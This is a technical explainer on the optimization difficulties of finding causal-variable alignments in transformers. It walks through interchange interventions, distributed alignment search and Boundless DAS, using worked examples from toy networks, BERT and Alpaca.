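# Optimization difficulties in searching for distributed subspace alignments across transformer layers

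## What the search looks for, and the limits of exhaustive search

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. One branch, causal abstraction, tests guesses about the algorithm inside the network. A researcher writes down a short procedure with named intermediate quantities, such as the carried digit in addition, and then checks by experiment whether some part of the network plays the role of each quantity. The check is simple once the researcher knows which part to test, but finding that part is much harder because even a small language model contains an enormous number of candidates. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in 2023, used gradient descent for part of this search, the same method of gradually reducing error that trains neural networks. Researchers still had to do the rest by trial and error, and a failed search can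 look just like a wrong guess about the algorithm.

### The network as a grid

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of d numbers. Every layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of this running total as a "residual stream". Within a layer, the attention step moves information between tokens, while the feedforward step works on each token's vector separately (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024, *Formulation*). After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

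The internal state of a transformer on one input is a grid of vectors, with layers along one side and token positions along the other. Each cell is called a site. BERT, an older language model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A 20-token input therefore gives 240 sites and 184,320 numbers, which are often called neurons in this literature. In an addition problem, the digits enter at the tokens for the two numbers, and the answer has to reach the last token by the final layer. Any intermediate result could sit in many of the cells in between.

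### Causal models and alignments

A causal model, or high-level model, is a small algorithm with named variables, proposed as an account of what the network computes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses one for two-digit addition. This causal model splits each number into its ones digit and tens digit. Its carry variable equals 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer comes from the ones digits alone, and the rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits and the carry.

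A network could produce the same sums by other procedures, such as memorising a table of answers or estimating the total and then correcting the last digit. Researchers cannot tell from correct outputs alone which procedure the network uses, so they have to examine its internal computations.

An alignment is a proposed match between a variable of the causal model and a part of the network's state. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DAS, defines it as a set of network variables for each causal variable, and a function that translates the values of the network variables into values of the causal variables. The match is obvious for inputs and outputs, but nobody knows it in advance for the carry.

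If the carry is aligned with a certain site, it can be read from that site, and the rest of the network also uses that part of the state as the carry. Changing that part therefore changes the answer in the way the causal model predicts.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

Researchers test this claim with an interchange intervention. It needs two inputs: a base, whose run they alter, and a source, which supplies the replacement values. In Mueller and colleagues' example, the base is 17+25 and the source is 30+47.

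The causal model's prediction is easy to work out by hand. For 17+25, the ones digits give 7+5=12, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens give 1+2+1=4, so the answer is 42. For 30+47, the ones digits give 0+7=7, so the carry is 0. If the carry in 17+25 is forced to 0, as in 30+47, the last digit is still 2, but the tens give 1+2+0=3 and the answer becomes 32. A network that carries the one should also produce this wrong sum when its carry is set to 0.

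In the network, the researcher runs 30+47 and records the values in the part of the state that the alignment selects. The researcher then runs 17+25, overwrites that part with the recorded values, and lets the remaining layers finish. An output of 32 is evidence for the alignment. If the output stays at 42, the swap did not change the carry. An output of 77 would mean that the swap brought over the whole answer to 30+47, so this part of the state holds more than the carry.

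A swap on one pair of inputs is weak evidence, so researchers repeat it on many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction.

At 100% IIA, the causal model has predicted the result of every swap tested. If the swaps covered every possible input, the causal model would be an exact simplification of the network under that alignment, but in practice they cover only a sample. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) caution in *PLOT* that a high IIA supports the alignment on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact match.

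The chance score depends on the task and on how the pairs are chosen. The 2023 DAS experiments used tasks with two equally common labels, so guessing scores 50%. On an addition task, a random guess would almost never be right, but a swap that does nothing can still score well. Mueller and colleagues point out that with a randomly chosen source, swapping the carry should change the answer only about half the time. A site unrelated to the carry leaves the answer unchanged, which is correct for the other half, so it scores about 50%. They therefore drew half of their pairs from cases where the answer must change. By the same arithmetic, this lowers such a site's score to about 25%.

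A low IIA is harder to interpret because it counts against only one combination of causal model and location. The network may not compute the variable, or it may compute it somewhere the researcher did not look.

### Testing candidates by hand

From about 2020 to 2022, researchers mostly picked the candidates themselves and tested them one at a time. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studied BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where the network had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", but without the "not" the implication runs the other way. The causal model had one intermediate variable, the relation between the two differing words, and reversed that relation when the sentences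 were negated.

They cut the grid down to 36 sites: all 12 layers above the two differing words and above BERT's classification token. Testing all 36 in full was still too much, so they ran a random sample of swaps across them and chose the most promising site (layer 3, above the changed word in the second sentence). There they ran about 7 million swaps, one for every pair among their 2,678 examples. The network matched the causal model throughout four groups of examples, the largest of which had 98 members. Groups of that size are very unlikely to arise by chance. Although 98 examples is under 4% of the dataset, they suggested that the real agreement might be wider, because they had examined only one site thoroughly, the network might store the relation at different sites for different inputs, and whole vectors might be too coarse a unit to swap.

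A year later, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied sentences with quantifiers, negation and modifiers, using a causal model with many more variables. They wrote that testing every hypothesis about location "would be intractable". For each variable they searched only above tokens they judged relevant, mostly the words of the phrase in question and BERT's special tokens. Each site still required a million swaps. For the variable that compares the object phrases of the two sentences, the best site was in the fourth layer, above the first sentence's adjective, though someone testing only one token might well have chosen the noun.

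Tests that need less computation can help draw up the shortlist. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, by researchers from the same group, describes using two of them. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a variable's value from the network's state. The other is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the network contributes to the output. Probes were poor guides. In the 2020 study they could read the word relation at 34 of the 36 sites, so they would have eliminated only two. In the 2021 study they succeeded at nearly every site, while swaps worked at only a few. Evidently a network can hold plenty of information that no later part of it uses. Attribution did better, as its high scores were at the sites where swaps worked. But a single score per site does not show which variable the site holds.

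### Counting groups of neurons

The studies of 2020 and 2021 swapped whole vectors. A vector may hold several variables at once, so the obvious refinement is to swap only some of its neurons. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) had already intervened on specific neurons in a study of gender bias in language models. However, a vector contains too many possible groups of neurons to test them all.

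Take a single layer of 32 neurons, and suppose the researcher somehow knows that the variable occupies exactly 16 of them. The number of possible groups is

C(32, 16) = 32! / (16! × 16!) = 601,080,390.

If the size of the group is also unknown, there are 2³² possibilities, or about 4.3 billion, in just one layer of a toy network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues timed a brute-force search that tried only a few groups of neighbouring neurons and estimated how long a full search would take at the same speed. The table gives their figures for a single layer. The BERT search covers the vector at one token.

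| Network | Groups tried | Time taken | All possible groups | Estimated time for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, 16 of 32 neurons | 32 | 31 seconds | about 6 × 10⁸ | about 6 × 10⁸ seconds (19 years) |
| BERT, 32 of 768 neurons | 5 | 198 seconds | about 4 × 10⁵⁶ | about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds |

Faster hardware might make the search in the first row feasible, but not the one in the second. Trying only neighbouring neurons can miss good alignments, since the numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and there is no reason to expect a variable to occupy adjacent ones. The toy network had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. For a causal model that first checks each pair separately, the best group of neighbours reached an IIA of 60%, not far above chance. DAS found alignments at or close to 100% for the same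 causal model, so the low score was due to the search, not the network.

### Variables that no group of neurons holds

Even unlimited computing time would not be enough, because a variable need not occupy a group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this in the 2023 paper with a network of two hidden neurons that computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, each of which is 0 or 1. The first layer rotates (p, q) by 20 degrees, so the first neuron holds 0.94p − 0.34q and the second holds 0.34p + 0.94q. The network outputs "true" when the two add up to more than 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four possible inputs.

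Suppose the causal model has a variable that stores p. Take p=0, q=1 as the base and p=1, q=1 as the source. After the swap, the causal model computes 1 AND 1, which is true. In the network, there are only three groups of neurons to try:

- Swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output is false.
- Swapping the second gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, which is also false.
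- Swapping both gives true, but only because it copies the entire source. With p=1, q=1 as the base and p=1, q=0 as the source, the same swap gives false where the causal model gives true.

An exhaustive search would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for p, because p lies along a direction that mixes both neurons. If the researcher rotates the two-neuron vector back by 20 degrees, its first coordinate is exactly p and its second is exactly q. Swapping that first coordinate and then undoing the rotation reproduces the causal model's answer on every pair.

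There is reason to expect the same in real transformers. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, because one could rotate every vector in the stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. A search over neurons may therefore sometimes succeed, but a given variable is not guaranteed to line up with them. And unlike groups of neurons, which are finite in number, directions form a continuum, so nobody can test them one by one.

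### Five choices

A search for one variable in a transformer has to settle five things:

1. The layer at which to make the swap.
2. The token position, which may differ from one input to the next.
3. The subspace size k, meaning how many of the d dimensions to swap. Too few leave part of the variable behind, and too many bring other information along.
4. The direction, meaning which k-dimensional subspace of the vector to swap.
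5. The random start. A search by gradient descent begins from a random guess, and different guesses can lead to different results.

Each of these choices multiplies the number of training runs. In their BERT experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used one token, three layers, three subspace sizes and three random starts, which comes to 27 runs for a single causal model. Covering 12 layers and 20 tokens with the same subspace sizes and number of random starts would take 2,160 runs.

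Later methods automated the choices one at a time. DAS learns the direction, and its successor, Boundless DAS, also learns the subspace size. Laird (2024) notes in *Distributed Alignment Search* that analysts had previously chosen this size by exhaustive search. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the token. Chang and colleagues' method narrows down the layers and tokens before anyone trains a rotation. To deal with the random start, researchers have usually run the search several times and kept the best result.

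## Learning a rotation by gradient descent

DAS learns the direction, which is one of the five choices. The analyst picks a site and a subspace size k, and the search starts from a random rotation of the vector at that site. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation a little at a time, until swapping k of the rotated coordinates changes the network's answer in the way the causal model predicts. A small turn usually changes the output by a small amount, so a computer can calculate which way to turn next. Geiger and colleagues released the method in March 2023.

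### One training step

Before training, the researcher freezes the network's weights, so only the rotation can change. If the weights could also change, training might build the causal model into the network instead of finding it there. Interchange intervention training, an earlier technique from the same group, builds the causal model in on purpose. DAS reuses that technique's objective but trains the rotation instead of the weights.

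Each step of the search then goes as follows:

1. Take a base, a source, and the answer that the causal model gives after the swap. In the addition example, the base is 17+25, the source is 30+47 and the answer is 32.
2. Run both inputs as far as the chosen site and record the two vectors, h_base and h_source.
3. Rotate both vectors.
4. Overwrite k coordinates of the rotated base vector with the same coordinates of the rotated source vector.
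5. Rotate the result back and let the remaining layers finish.
6. Compare the network's output with the causal model's answer.
7. Adjust the rotation to reduce the error.

The comparison uses cross-entropy. When there is a single right answer, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to it. If the network gives 32 a probability of 0.9 after the swap, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives 32 a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. DAS looks for the rotation that minimises the total over all the training pairs:

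loss = −Σ log P(causal model's answer | base run after the swap).

Backpropagation through the layers above the site computes how the loss changes with each entry of the rotation, and gradient descent uses these derivatives to adjust the rotation.

Steps 3 to 5 reduce to one line of algebra. Let Q be a matrix with d rows and k columns, where each column is one of the directions to swap. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying a vector h by Qᵀ gives its k coordinates along those directions, and multiplying again by Q turns these coordinates back into a vector of d numbers. QQᵀh is therefore the part of h that lies in the chosen subspace. The swap removes this part from the base and puts in the source's:

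h_new = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base).

*What is DAS doing?*, a short note on the method, uses vectors of four numbers to check that the formula gives the same result as rotating, swapping and rotating back. If the variable occupies the second and third coordinates, a base (a, b, c, d) and a source (e, f, g, h) give (a, f, g, d) either way. According to the note, pyvene, a software library for such experiments, uses the formula.

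The formula contains only the k swapped directions, so the rest of the rotation has no effect on the result. The choice of axes within the subspace has no effect either, because rotating the columns of Q within the subspace leaves QQᵀ unchanged. An alignment with k=2 therefore identifies a plane, and the two axes that the search returns need not be meaningful individually.

A causal model with several variables needs a separate set of columns for each variable, with all the columns orthogonal to one another. Each variable can take its value from a different source, while the rest of the vector keeps its base value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this remainder as a subspace for activity irrelevant to the causal model.

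### The two-neuron network again

The AND network from the previous section is small enough to check by hand. Its output is

1.28p + 0.60q − 1.8,

and the network answers "true" when this is above zero. That gives 0.08 for the input (1,1), −0.52 for (1,0), −1.20 for (0,1) and −1.80 for (0,0).

As the previous section showed, copying only the first neuron from the source (1,1) into the base (0,1) fails because the output is −0.26, which counts as "false", while the causal model gives "true".

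The direction that carries p is Q = (0.94, 0.34). The two neurons' activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source, so the source minus the base is also (0.94, 0.34). This difference lies entirely along Q, so the formula adds all of it to the base. The new vector equals the source vector, (0.60, 1.28), the output is 0.08, and the network's answer is "true".

A source of (1,0) is a stricter test because it differs from the base in both p and q. Its neurons hold (0.94, 0.34), which differs from the base by (1.28, −0.60). The component of this difference along Q is exactly 1, so the swap again adds (0.94, 0.34). This copies the source's p and keeps the base's q, so the network ends up in the state it would have for (1,1), an input that appeared in neither run.

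With two neurons and k=1, a single angle determines the direction, so one can scan the full range of angles. The scan below applies the swap formula to the weights of Geiger and colleagues' network for all 16 combinations of a base and a source, though the scan itself is not from their work. An angle of zero is the direction that carries p, and positive angles turn towards the direction that carries q.

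| Direction swapped | Angle | Correct pairs out of 16 | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −20° | 15 | 94% |
| | −10° | 15 | 94% |
| Around the direction that carries p | −6.2° to +3.5° | 16 | 100% |
| | +5° | 15 | 94% |
| | +10° | 14 | 88% |
| | +30° | 12 | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | +70° | 11 | 69% |
| Direction that carries q | +90° | 10 | 63% |

IIA reaches 100% only between −6.2° and +3.5°, a window of just under 10° out of a possible 180°. Below −6.2°, the swap transfers too little of p, and the pair with base (0,1) and source (1,1) fails. Above +3.5°, the swap also transfers some of the source's q, and the first pair to fail has base (1,1) and source (1,0). The answer for that pair should stay "true", but the source's q=0 lowers the output enough to change it to "false". The window is narrow largely because the network's output on (1,1) is only 0.08 above zero.

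Directions well outside the window still score highly. For example, neuron 1 is 20° off and fails on only one pair. Swapping nothing would get 12 pairs right, because "false" is the correct answer for most of them. Geiger and colleagues balanced the two labels in their experiments, which removes this advantage.

The scan also shows why DAS does not train on IIA directly. IIA changes in jumps and is flat in between. From −25° to −6° it stays at 15 out of 16, so it has no slope there to determine which way to rotate. The output for the failing pair changes smoothly, from −0.26 at −20° to −0.06 at −10° and 0.08 at 0°. Cross-entropy depends on these values, so it has a slope that gradient descent can follow.

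A run that reaches the lowest possible loss may still not reach the highest possible IIA, because the two can be best at different directions. If the toy network's output is treated as the log-odds of "true" (an added assumption, since the original network gives only a yes or no), the total cross-entropy is lowest at about −10°, outside the window. At that angle the network narrowly fails on one pair, but lower loss on other pairs more than makes up for it. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the network more confident without changing any of its answers, and moves the minimum back towards 0°.

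Real activation vectors have many more dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is typically within about 2° of perpendicular to the one the analyst wants, so a random guess would almost never fall in a window like this one.

### Keeping the directions at right angles

If gradient descent could change the entries of Q freely, the columns would soon stop being orthogonal unit vectors, and the formula would no longer perform a swap. In the AND network, stretching the direction of neuron 1 by 14% makes the formula add 1.3 times the difference between source and base. For base (0,1) and source (1,1), this sets the first neuron to 0.88, a value it takes on none of the four inputs. The output rises to 0.02, which counts as "true", and the other 15 pairs stay correct. The search would therefore report 100% accuracy for a direction that is 20° off. Geiger and colleagues likewise call the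 orthogonality constraint crucial because it allows rotation but not scaling.

They enforced orthogonality with a standard PyTorch function, *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*, whose current documentation lists three methods. In each, gradient descent adjusts an unconstrained set of numbers, and the function converts them into a matrix that is orthogonal by construction.

The first is the matrix exponential. It starts from a matrix A that is skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. The series exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + … then always gives a rotation. For two neurons, A contains one free number, the angle θ:

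A = [0, −θ; θ, 0] gives exp(A) = [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ].

The second is the Cayley map, (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹, which also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into a rotation but avoids the infinite series. The third multiplies together mirror reflections known as Householder reflections. According to PyTorch's documentation, the first two often converge faster than the third but take longer to compute when the matrix is very thin, as it is when k is much smaller than d.

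In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) also used the matrix exponential to learn the best set of axes for 12 language models. They measured how well single axes correlated with neurons in other models, human brain responses to sentences, and linguistic features such as grammatical correctness. The models' own neurons did slightly better than randomly rotated axes. When they compared one model with each of the others, for instance, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original neurons and 0.25 after a random rotation. Learned rotations did better than the original neurons for every model on every measure, mostly by a wide margin. These correlations do not show what a swap would do, but they suggest that a search restricted to neurons would miss a good deal.

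### Learning fewer columns

In 2023 Geiger and colleagues learned the whole rotation, a d × d matrix, although the swap uses only some of its columns. They noted in an appendix that a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional vector needs about 512 × 2 = 1,024 numbers, while the full matrix has 262,144.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used this shortcut on Llama 2 7B, a language model with vectors of 4,096 numbers. The paper introduces a benchmark that tests whether methods can separate related facts, such as a city's country and its language. A full rotation would have 16.8 million entries, while 128 columns have about 524,000. Training with 128 columns took about 50 seconds per 1,000 base–source pairs on a single graphics processor. Masking, which learns which existing neurons to swap and needs no rotation, took about 35 seconds.

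Learning fewer parameters does not always reduce computation. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.parametrizations* shows that the exponential and Cayley methods build the full d × d matrix and then discard the unneeded columns. The Householder method, the default for non-square matrices, works on the k columns directly, but the default settings still keep a d × d matrix in memory as a starting point.

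### Two equality tests in a small network

The first of the 2023 paper's two experiments used the toy network that answers "true" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. The causal model has one variable for whether the left pair matches and one for whether the right pair does.

In the base input (A, A, B, B), both pairs match and the answer is "true". In the source input (A, B, C, C), the left pair does not match. Swapping the source's left variable into the base should change the answer to "false", because only the right pair now counts as matching. Geiger and colleagues trained each rotation on 640,000 examples of this kind. In some, one swapped variable came from one source, and in others, both variables were swapped, each from a different source.

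The experiment covered each of the network's three hidden layers separately. The table gives the IIA for the causal model with both variables. The subspace size is per variable, so the two together take up twice as many dimensions.

| Neurons per layer | Subspace size (k) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 88% | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 2 | 97% | 54% | 50% |
| 16 | 8 | 100% | 57% | 50% |
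| 32 | 2 | 93% | 63% | 49% |
| 32 | 4 | 97% | 63% | 49% |
| 32 | 16 | 99% | 67% | 53% |

The search finds an almost perfect match between the network and the causal model in the first layer, but does no better than guessing in the third. This is probably because the network combines the two comparisons early on and then needs only the final answer. An analyst who had tried only the third layer might have concluded that the network never makes the two comparisons.

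The subspace size has a smaller effect. In the first layer of the 16-neuron network, one direction per variable is enough to reach 88%. With eight directions per variable (k=8), the two variables take up the entire layer.

Geiger and colleagues also tested two other causal models that solve the task equally well. One stores only whether the left pair matches, and it reached 90% in the first layer with k=8. The other stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step. It scored 52%, so the search did not find a good alignment for every causal model that solves the task. As a further control, they ran DAS on untrained networks, and those with small hidden layers scored only at chance.

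A test of whether the rotation was necessary replaced the best learned rotation with the closest match that used whole neurons. IIA in the first layer fell to 73%, which is better than the 60% from searching groups of neighbouring neurons but far below the IIA with the learned rotation.

### Negation and word meaning in BERT

The second experiment again used BERT and the sentence pairs from the 2020 study, but this time the causal model had a yes-or-no variable for negation as well as one for the relation between the two differing words.

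For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". If the negation variable takes its value from a source pair about people who are *not* playing sitars, the answer for the taxi pair should change to "does not imply".

Geiger and colleagues searched only the vector at BERT's classification token, written [CLS], because BERT makes its final decision from this token. They tried layers 7, 9 and 11 with three subspace sizes, again counted per variable. For the causal model with both variables, IIA was:

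| Subspace size (k) | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 65% | 96% | 91% |
| 128 | 65% | 99% | 92% |
| 256 | 67% | 100% | 86% |

The layer again matters more than the subspace size. Two layers below the best one, the score is a third lower, and quadrupling k hardly helps. At layer 7, the [CLS] vector may not yet contain all the necessary information from the other tokens. If so, the variables could be present at the positions of the words themselves, which this experiment did not test. The 2020 study had found its best site at layer 3, at the position of the changed word.

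At layer 11, the largest subspace gives the lowest score. A causal model with only the word relation still scores 100% at that layer and subspace size, so the difficulty seems to come from negation or from separating the two variables.

A perfect score did not establish what BERT stores. At layer 9, a causal model that records only the identity of one of the two words reached 96%. Geiger and colleagues then tested whether half the dimensions of the subspace they had found for the word relation held the identity of a word. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one within the subspace, which reached 97% to 98%. They concluded that the supposed relation was a "data structure" containing the two words, which later layers could compare. Swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation between them, so IIA for the relation alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

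The same test on the toy network gave 51%. Its subspace for the left comparison did not contain the identity of the first object, which supports the view that the network stores the result of the comparison itself.

### The cost of one site

Geiger and colleagues measured the toy network's scores on the same pairs they used to train the rotation. They plotted accuracy on unseen pairs separately for both experiments. Each number in the two tables is the best of three runs from different random starts.

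Finding an alignment in a single layer took 502 seconds for the toy network and 1,105 seconds for BERT. The total time grows with the number of sites searched but, unlike in an exhaustive search, not with the number of possible groups of neurons. At 1,105 seconds per run, the 27 runs for one causal model take about eight hours, and the 2,160 runs needed to cover every layer and 20 tokens would take nearly four weeks.

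Rotating all tokens together would avoid a search over tokens, but Geiger and colleagues ruled this out because the matrix would be too large. BERT accepts up to 512 tokens, so a full rotation would have (512 × 768)² entries, or about 155 billion. (The paper gives 15.4 billion, apparently a factor-of-ten error.) Searching each token separately keeps the matrices small but requires separate runs for every token.

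Gradient descent cannot move the search from one site to another either. The loss shows how to turn the directions within the chosen vector, but not whether another layer or token would have been better. Later software still leaves the choice of sites to the analyst. In Stanford NLP's *IOI with DAS*, a tutorial on how GPT-2 identifies which person in a sentence receives something, the code combines a hand-written list of five token positions with all 12 layers, which makes 60 sites. Gradient descent in DAS also cannot adjust the subspace size k, because k has to be a whole number that the analyst fixes before training.

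## Learning the size of the subspace in a 7-billion-parameter model

In May 2023, two months after the release of DAS, Wu, Geiger and colleagues introduced Boundless DAS in *Interpretability at Scale*. Boundless DAS learns the subspace size k together with the rotation. They used it to study Alpaca, a version of the LLaMA language model trained to follow instructions, which has 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Trying every k at a single site would take 4,096 runs, or 256 days at about 1.5 hours per run on one graphics processor.

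### A boundary that can move

Gradient descent cannot adjust a whole number, so Boundless DAS replaces k with a boundary that can take any value between 0 and d. The method swaps the rotated coordinates before the boundary and leaves the rest unchanged. One boundary is enough because the rotation can move the directions that carry the variable to the front.

A sharp cut-off would still make the loss jump whenever the boundary passed a coordinate. Wu and colleagues made it gradual by giving each coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1:

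weight(i) = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here b₁ and b₂ are the start and end of the variable's block of coordinates. The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The first factor is close to 1 for coordinates well past the start of the block, and the second for those well before its end. The temperature β sets how blurred the two edges are.

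The weight then determines how much of the source goes into each rotated coordinate:

new value = (1 − weight) × base value + weight × source value.

The table shows the weights for six coordinates, with the block running from 0 to 3.5.

| Coordinate | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | At evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1 |
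| 4 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |

Suppose β is 0.5 and the fourth coordinate is 2 in the base and 6 in the source. Its new value is 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 6 = 3.08. If the boundary moves from 3.5 to 3.6, the source's weight rises from 0.27 to 0.31 and the new value rises to 3.24. The network's output also changes slightly, so gradient descent can use that change to adjust the boundary.

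Wu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training. At a temperature of 50, the weight takes about 220 coordinates to fall from 90% to 10% at the end of a wide block, so the loss reflects a broad range of possible sizes. At 0.1, the same fall takes less than one coordinate, and the blend is almost a true swap. For the final test they set every weight to 0 or 1, so the reported IIA comes from ordinary interchange interventions with a whole number of dimensions.

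For two variables, the method places two blocks side by side and learns where they end. In the Alpaca experiment, both blocks had to be the same size, so each could take up at most half of the vector.

### What the method saves

Wu and colleagues calculate that the number of DAS runs needed at a site grows with the length of the vector, whereas Boundless DAS needs only one run. This comparison assumes that an analyst would otherwise try every subspace size k. Geiger and colleagues tried only three sizes on BERT, and by that standard Boundless DAS saves two runs out of three. It also removes the need to guess which sizes to try, and Wu and colleagues warn that a shortlist chosen by rule of thumb can miss real structure.

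This saving requires training more of the rotation matrix. If k is fixed, the analyst can train just k columns, but here the boundary could end up anywhere, so Wu and colleagues trained the full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The boundaries add only two parameters in the tutorial code that Wu later published.

Researchers still have to find the right layer and token position by trial and error. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the learned boundaries as making DAS more scalable. This is true for the subspace size but not for the sweep over layers and tokens, because each run still trains one rotation for one layer and one token position. Joining even ten of Alpaca's token vectors would make the rotation too large for the processors Wu and colleagues had.

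### Four accounts of a price check

Wu and colleagues needed a task that Alpaca could do and that involved an intermediate step. They tried mathematics, logic and programming problems on several models of that period, mostly without success, and settled on a price-tagging game. The prompt gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a price, all from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars, and Alpaca has to answer "Yes" if the price lies between the bounds and "No" otherwise. Alpaca made too many errors on very narrow and very wide brackets, so they used only brackets 2.50 to 7.50 dollars wide. Alpaca answered 85% of those questions correctly.

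They compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary** has one yes-or-no variable, whether the price is above the lower bound. The last step does everything else.
- **Left and right boundary** has a second yes-or-no variable, whether the price is below the upper bound. The answer is "Yes" if both hold.
- **Mid-point distance** stores the mid-point of the two bounds, then checks whether the price is within half a bracket of it.
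- **Bracket identity** stores the two bounds together as an interval and compares the price with it at the end.

One of the paper's examples shows how a swap tests the left-boundary model. The base has a bracket of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, which is too low. The source has a bracket of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50, which is too high. Alpaca should answer "No" to both. If the swap transfers only the result of the source's lower-bound check, which the source passes, then the base passes both checks and the answer becomes "Yes". Copying the entire source would leave the answer at "No", so this pair can distinguish the variable from the final answer.

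### Counting the runs

Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. At each layer they tried every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, plus the token just before the price as a control. Alpaca processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the representation at the control token cannot contain information about the price. A high score there for a boundary variable would mean something was wrong with the method.

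Their score map has 13 columns for the tokens and seven rows for the layers, or 91 sites. They started the search from three random seeds at each site and kept the best result, because gradient descent can get stuck in a local optimum. That makes 273 runs for one causal model and 1,092 for all four. At 1.5 hours per run, all 1,092 runs would take a little over four days on their 16 processors. All their experiments, including the follow-up tests, took about two weeks.

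A full sweep of all 82 prompt tokens and all 32 layers would have taken 7,872 runs for a single causal model, or about a month on the same hardware. The team reduced the number of runs by skipping most layers and ignoring the first 69 tokens.

Each run used 20,000 training pairs, and the final scores come from 1,000 separate pairs. High scores therefore cannot be due to the rotation memorising its training data.

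### Scores for the four causal models

The table gives the best IIA at any site. The baseline is the approximate score when a random rotation replaces the learned one. The last column is the standard deviation of the scores across all sites, calculated from the variances Wu and colleagues report.

| Causal model | Best IIA | Baseline | Spread across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 90% | 50% | 14 points |
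| Left and right boundary | 86% | 50% | 11 points |
| Mid-point distance | 70% | 60% | 2 points |
| Bracket identity | 72% | 60% | 3 points |

The two boundary models score 36 to 40 points above their baselines, while the other two score only 10 to 12 points above theirs. The baselines vary because the causal models differ in how often a swap should change the answer. The mid-point model's raw score of 70% is therefore less impressive than it looks.

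Alpaca's accuracy of 85% limits how well any of the four causal models can score, since they always give the right answer and Alpaca does not. IIA can occasionally exceed task accuracy, as it does for the left-boundary model, when a swap happens to put the network in a state from which it answers correctly. When Wu and colleagues used only examples that Alpaca had answered correctly, the best score for the two-variable model rose from 86% to 88%. On examples Alpaca had answered incorrectly, the best score was 71%.

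Aligning two variables at once lowered the best score slightly, from 90% to 86%. This search is harder because it has to fit both variables into separate blocks of equal size. The lower score is therefore weak evidence against the second variable, particularly as 86% is still above Alpaca's task accuracy.

The evidence against the mid-point and bracket models, which Wu and colleagues call inaccurate, is weaker than the evidence for the boundary models. Both the mid-point and the bracket depend only on the two bounds, which come earlier in the prompt than any token in the search. Alpaca might store either variable in its representations at the instruction tokens and use it when it processes the price. The low scores are evidence against these variables being at the tokens and layers tested, but they do not rule them out elsewhere.

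### The map of scores

For the two boundary models, the scores are high in two regions and near the baseline almost everywhere else. One region is at the lower layers, just after the price, with a peak near token 75 at layer 10. The other is at higher layers, near the end of the prompt. Between them, at tokens 76 to 79, the scores suddenly drop, and they recover by the last token, number 81. (The first version of the map had its layers upside down, which the team later corrected.)

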